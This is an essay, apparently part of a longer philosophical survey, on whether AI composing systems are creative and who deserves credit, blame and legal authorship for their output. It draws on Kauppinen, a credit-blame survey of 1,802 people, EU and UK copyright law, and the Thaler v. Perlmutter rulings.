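Society may well need rules about composing machines, as the pragmatic argument holds, but those rules don't have to favour the machines. One possible rule is that the machine is a tool and whoever operates it is responsible. Lawmakers could also give machines legal status without first deciding whether they have moral status. A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court, although hardly anyone thinks it has feelings, and lawmakers didn't need a theory of creativity to allow this.

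"Creative" is a vague word, so it can be legitimate to choose a definition because it is useful. Psychologists comparing students' ideas and critics trying to understand a painter might reasonably choose different definitions, just as lawmakers choose an age at which people become adults. None of these choices has to match a hidden fact about what the word means.

But choosing a definition can't give a machine interests. If anglers defined "pain" so that fish couldn't have it, a hook would hurt a fish as much or as little as before. The pragmatic argument also becomes circular if people use it to establish moral standing. Someone who accepts the formal theory because it allows machines to have a moral status can't use the theory as independent evidence that machines deserve one. Zanzarella advises people to state their theoretical assumptions and discuss them critically before making any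 moral decision. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow if people choose their assumptions to suit the decision.

A theory that gives machines moral status might be convenient for musicians who want to credit a machine as a collaborator, but not for a company that rents out composing systems by the hour. Long and colleagues warn that mistakes in either direction could do serious harm. Denying that an AI system matters morally when it does could harm the system, and treating one as if it matters when it doesn't could harm people and animals whose interests are put second. They think people have been slow to accept the evidence that animals matter partly because people depend on industries that kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates a year. Zanzarella treats the music industry's dependence on composing machines as a reason to give them a moral status, but that dependence could equally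 make people reluctant to notice if the machines had one.

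## Credit, blame and authorship

Even if a program can't be wronged, someone may have to answer for what it writes. Suppose Dan, who runs a small town's news page, asks a song generator for "a funny song about our mayor". The chorus is superb, but in the second verse the mayor takes money from a property developer. This is false, and nothing in Dan's request suggested it. Dan skims the lyrics and posts the song.

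A creator can receive at least four things for a work. Aesthetic admiration is a response to the work itself, such as delight in a song's chorus. Moral credit is praise someone deserves for bringing the work about. Blame is what someone deserves for any harm the work does. Legal authorship is a status that carries rights, such as the right to stop others from copying the work.

Credit, blame and authorship for Dan's song go to different parties. The chorus deserves admiration whoever wrote it. Dan deserves hardly any credit for typing six words, but he deserves blame for publishing an accusation against a real person without checking it. The company behind the generator may share the blame if it knew that its system invents crimes and did little about it. Dan or the company might be the legal author in Britain, while in the United States the song may well have no legal author.

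People can admire a song that nobody deserves credit for, just as they admire valleys. The argument from praise concerned the word "creative", so people can still call the chorus delightful. Calling a rhyme "clever" can mean that it is surprising and apt, or that its writer was clever, and only the first can be true if there was no writer. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI-generated text has a curator who discovers it instead of an author who creates it. Readers can still find literary meaning in the text by asking what an imagined author would have meant. They could enjoy the song's irony in this way without crediting Dan with it.

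### Credit without effort

Effort is a poor guide to credit in the arts, even though Dan's lack of effort seems to explain why he deserves so little. *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* (Kauppinen 2021) gives the example of Picasso's quick drawing of Don Quixote and Sancho Panza. Kauppinen thinks it would have been less of an achievement if Picasso had slaved over the same picture for three years. Marcel Duchamp made *Fountain* in 1917 by buying a urinal, turning it round, signing it "R. Mutt" and giving it a title.

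Gwen Bradford, who explains difficulty in terms of effort, can say that a virtuoso's real achievement was acquiring the skill that now makes a hard piece easy. Kauppinen replies that making good pictures never became easy for Picasso, who presumably failed often, and that trying harder wouldn't have helped. In his view, something is difficult for a person if simply trying to do it doesn't make success likely. Unlike a marathon runner, who can succeed by making more effort, a poet who lacks an idea can't get one by willpower.

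If artists can't control when ideas come, it is puzzling that they deserve credit for them. Kauppinen answers this with Gary Watson's distinction between two kinds of responsibility. Holding people *accountable* for something means being ready to blame them for it, and philosophers commonly link this to control. Something is *attributable* to a person if it reveals who she is, even if she couldn't have avoided it. Andrew Marvell's phrase "vegetable love", for a love that would grow vast and slow if the lovers had endless time, was attributable to him because it showed how things struck him. He had what Kauppinen calls an aspirational aim, such as writing a striking line, which motivated him without specifying the line. He then noticed a possibility in the language that suited this aim because of his own history and what resonated with him emotionally.

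Langland-Hassan cites Kauppinen as an ally in arguing that creativity doesn't require intention, but the support is limited because Kauppinen thinks artists' new ideas come at least in the course of an intentional activity. Still, his account is more favorable to machines than one based on effort. A model that extends a pattern from one domain to another, as Marvell did from vegetables to feelings, does part of what Kauppinen describes. But Dan supplied the aim, and probably nothing resonates emotionally with the generator. The generator deserves credit for the chorus only if the chorus also reveals something about who the generator is, and there is little sign that it is anyone, since it would praise the mayor as readily as mock her.

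*Artificial achievements* (2023) makes the bolder claim that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's own account, and that the achievement belongs to the program. But by Kauppinen's standard, winning doesn't seem to have been difficult for AlphaGo, which won four of the five games just by playing as it normally did. A defender can answer that beating Lee would have been difficult for almost anyone else. Bradford says the same about the virtuoso's performance, but she places the virtuoso's own achievement in the years of practice. AlphaGo's training corresponds to that practice, and engineers designed and ran it, so the comparison gives them a large share of the credit.

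Someone who rejects hundreds of outputs before keeping one has a better claim to credit than Dan, but choosing isn't always creative. Kauppinen imagines that Anna suggests random words for the gap in Marvell's line and Belle accepts or rejects them. He thinks neither woman is creative, either alone or as a pair, because Belle does no more than a listener who recognises a good riff. Anna differs from a trained generator, whose suggestions depend on the request, but Belle resembles many of the people who use one. Duchamp also only chose something, but the difference seems to be that he saw a possibility in the urinal that the shop wasn't offering him. Someone who sees an unexpected use for a failed answer is more like Duchamp than someone who, like Belle, picks the best of forty answers to her own request.

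### Why blame is easier to earn

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that people deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice, but that recklessness or negligence is enough for blame. Picasso qualifies for credit because of his talent, whereas Dan showed no talent and was negligent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues foresee an odd situation in which people who work with language models are held responsible for failures but get less praise for successes.

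Public opinion fits this view fairly well. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues analysed answers from 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each person read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Depending on the version, the post turns out to be very helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and Robin wrote it unaided, with a standard language model, or with a model personalised on Robin's earlier writing. People rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

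Using the standard model instead of writing unaided reduced Robin's credit by about 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore. With the personalised model, Robin got nearly as much credit as for unaided writing. Using AI did not significantly change blame in the United States or China, but raised it by 11 to 13 points in Britain.

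The blame results are not very surprising, because Robin skims the post in every version and so is equally careless each time. Robin also got more blame than credit for the unaided post, so AI can't be the whole reason for the gap. Earp and colleagues caution that credit and blame ratings may not be directly comparable.

Sometimes nobody deserves blame either. If Dan had checked every claim, but a harmless-looking joke happened to echo a secret that only the mayor's family knew, the song would hurt her even though no one had been careless. A company also isn't automatically responsible when its model produces a false statement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statement that he had embezzled money. The journalist who received the statement had neither believed nor published it.

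Blaming the generator itself makes little sense if, as Rousse thinks, a moral agent must be able to stand by a claim or give it up for a reason. Scientific journals treat authorship similarly. The standard criteria for medical papers require every author to be accountable for the whole work, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list language models as authors for this reason. A model could therefore supply a paper's best idea without qualifying as an author.

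### The artists in the training data

Dan's chorus also depends on the songwriters whose work trained the generator. Aesthetics for Birds, a philosophy blog, notes that artists find such training exploitative and that some demand compensation. Demanding compensation requires a different argument from claiming credit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was about copying the books and didn't depend on whether they had helped Claude write anything good.

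Langland-Hassan argues against crediting the songwriters in the training data by pointing out that human artists also learn from other people's work. Bob Dylan owed a great deal to Woody Guthrie, and Amy Winehouse to Billie Holiday. This is a good reason to deny that everyone in the training data is a co-author, but not to deny that they deserve any credit. Dylan, after all, thanked Guthrie in a song. Dylan could also take credit for what he did with Guthrie's example, whereas nobody may be able to take the rest of the credit for Dan's chorus. That doesn't mean the songwriters get it all, since some of the credit may go to no one.

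Without the songwriters' work there would be no chorus, but leaving out any one songwriter would probably change very little. They seem to deserve credit as a group, as generations of English speakers do for the idioms a poet uses. An individual has a stronger claim when the output depends on that person's work in particular, as it did when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained versions of ChatGPT on single authors' complete works.

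The experiment about Robin didn't cover other people's work, but it is still relevant. The personalised model presumably earned Robin more credit because Robin's earlier writing had shaped the post. If earlier writing can earn Robin credit for a post that Robin barely read, it is hard to see why a stranger's earlier writing could never earn the stranger any. Robin, unlike the stranger, decided to produce and publish the post, but that decision matters more for blame than for credit. This is why the songwriters can deserve a little credit for the chorus without deserving any blame for the lie about the mayor.

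### Free choices and a personal touch

Zanzarella thinks copyright law contains a hidden theory of creativity. As he reads it, European law makes originality depend on the author's experiences, will and personal touch, which rules machines out from the start.

The European test comes from disputes about human work. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring company scanned newspaper articles and printed each search term with the five words on either side. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that copyright could protect even an eleven-word extract if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The Court said that writers achieve this through the choice, sequence and combination of words. In *Painer* (2011), newspapers had printed a photographer's portraits of Natascha Kampusch, an Austrian girl, taken before she was kidnapped. The Court held that a portrait photographer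 can give a picture a "personal touch" through free creative choices about such things as pose, lighting and framing.

Zanzarella is right that this test requires a human source. European copyright doesn't protect a work if no person's choices show in it. A Prague court refused to protect a DALL-E image in 2023 on broadly these grounds. But the test is much less demanding than he suggests, since eleven words from a newspaper can meet it without revealing anything about the journalist's life. In December 2025, the Court again required free and creative choices that are visible in the object, in two furniture cases, *Mio* and *konektra*. It added that judges may consider the designer's intentions, but that these are neither necessary nor decisive.

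"Original" in this legal sense also applies to different things from "creative". A dull business letter can be original. Poincaré's discovery about Fuchsian functions and AlphaGo's move 37 don't qualify for copyright, because copyright covers the expression of ideas, not ideas or methods themselves. In a 2012 case about football fixture lists, the Court made clear that hard work can't substitute for free choices. Judges can apply these rules without deciding whether Boden or Tolstoy was right about creativity, but they need a view about what counts as a person's choice.

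### A work with no human author

British law looks like better evidence for Zanzarella's view. Section 178 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a computer-generated work as one that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author of the work". He infers from this that the law generally treats the machine as a creative co-author and partly recognises it as an autonomous creator.

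Section 9(3) of the same Act counts against this reading. It provides that the author of such a work "shall be taken to be" the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for its creation. The Act never names the machine as an author or co-author. It treats the work as having no author in the ordinary sense, then assigns one so that the work has an owner.

The Act's treatment of moral rights supports the same conclusion. In copyright law, these are an author's personal rights, such as the right to be named and the right to object to distorted versions of the work. Sections 79 and 81 withhold both rights from computer-generated works, which would be strange if Parliament had regarded the machine, or even the person who made the arrangements, as a creator. Copyright in these works also lasts only fifty years from their making, instead of the usual seventy years after the author's death.

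It isn't always clear who made the arrangements. In 2006 the High Court held that the designer of an arcade pool game had made the arrangements for the images that appear on screen during play, and not the player, who contributed no artistic skill or labour. A judge might think Dan contributed just as little with his six words and name the company as author, although the company didn't know that anyone wanted a song about this mayor. A song must also be original to have copyright, and a work with no human author may fail the European test of originality, which the British courts have adopted. The British government consulted in December 2024 on abolishing copyright protection for such works, so its future is uncertain.

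### The Creativity Machine in court

In the United States, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" with the Creativity Machine, a program he had built, as its author. In his application, quoted in Reed Smith's *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act*, he described the picture as made "without any creative contribution from a human actor". The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the refusal.

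Judge Millett based her opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976, not on a theory of creativity. According to IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the Act bases the length of copyright on the author's life, makes joint authorship depend on intention, and generally refers to computer programs as machines or tools. These provisions don't fit a program as the author. Millett accepts that people might one day build creative non-humans that respond to economic incentives, and leaves that problem to Congress.

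The ruling leaves open whether someone who makes and uses an AI system can be the author of what it produces. The court didn't decide that question because Thaler had waived the argument that building the machine made him the author, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) suggests that the human authorship requirement amounts to nominally treating "the person who created, operated, or used" the machine as the author. If so, American law may end up close to the British rule.

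The U.S. Copyright Office is stricter. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) concludes that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. Creatively arranging or modifying the output can be enough, but writing prompts alone is not. In 2023 the Office refused to register Jason Allen's prizewinning Midjourney picture, although he said he had used at least 624 prompts. The Office's position resembles Kauppinen's view of Belle, except that it depends on who determined the expression rather than who was creative.

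In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). This left the appeals court's decision in place without endorsing its reasons. Greenberg and Ganir still treated the decision as intact that June (*Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?*, 2026). Under the Copyright Office's approach, anyone could copy Dan's chorus, but a newspaper that reprinted the verse about the mayor might be liable to her.

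### What legal authorship is for

Lawmakers can agree about how creative machines are and still disagree about who should own machine-made songs. The American constitution authorises copyright to promote progress, but the promise of royalties won't make a program write more songs. A legislature could give the rights to the companies that invest in machine-made music if it wanted more of it, or to nobody if it was more worried about human songwriters.

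The legal author of a work can be someone other than its creator, even when no machine is involved. If an employee writes something as part of her job, American law usually treats the employer as the author, so a film studio can be the author of a screenplay without contributing any ideas to it. Thaler also tried to use this rule, claiming that the Creativity Machine had made the picture for him as a work for hire. The court replied that works for hire must also be created by a human being.

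Legal status is no better as evidence of moral standing. If a legislature gave a program copyright because scientists had shown that it could suffer, the copyright would add no evidence beyond their findings. A lack of rights also doesn't show that something lacks moral standing. Under its manual, the US Copyright Office won't register a mural painted by an elephant, but nobody concludes from this that elephants can't be wronged.
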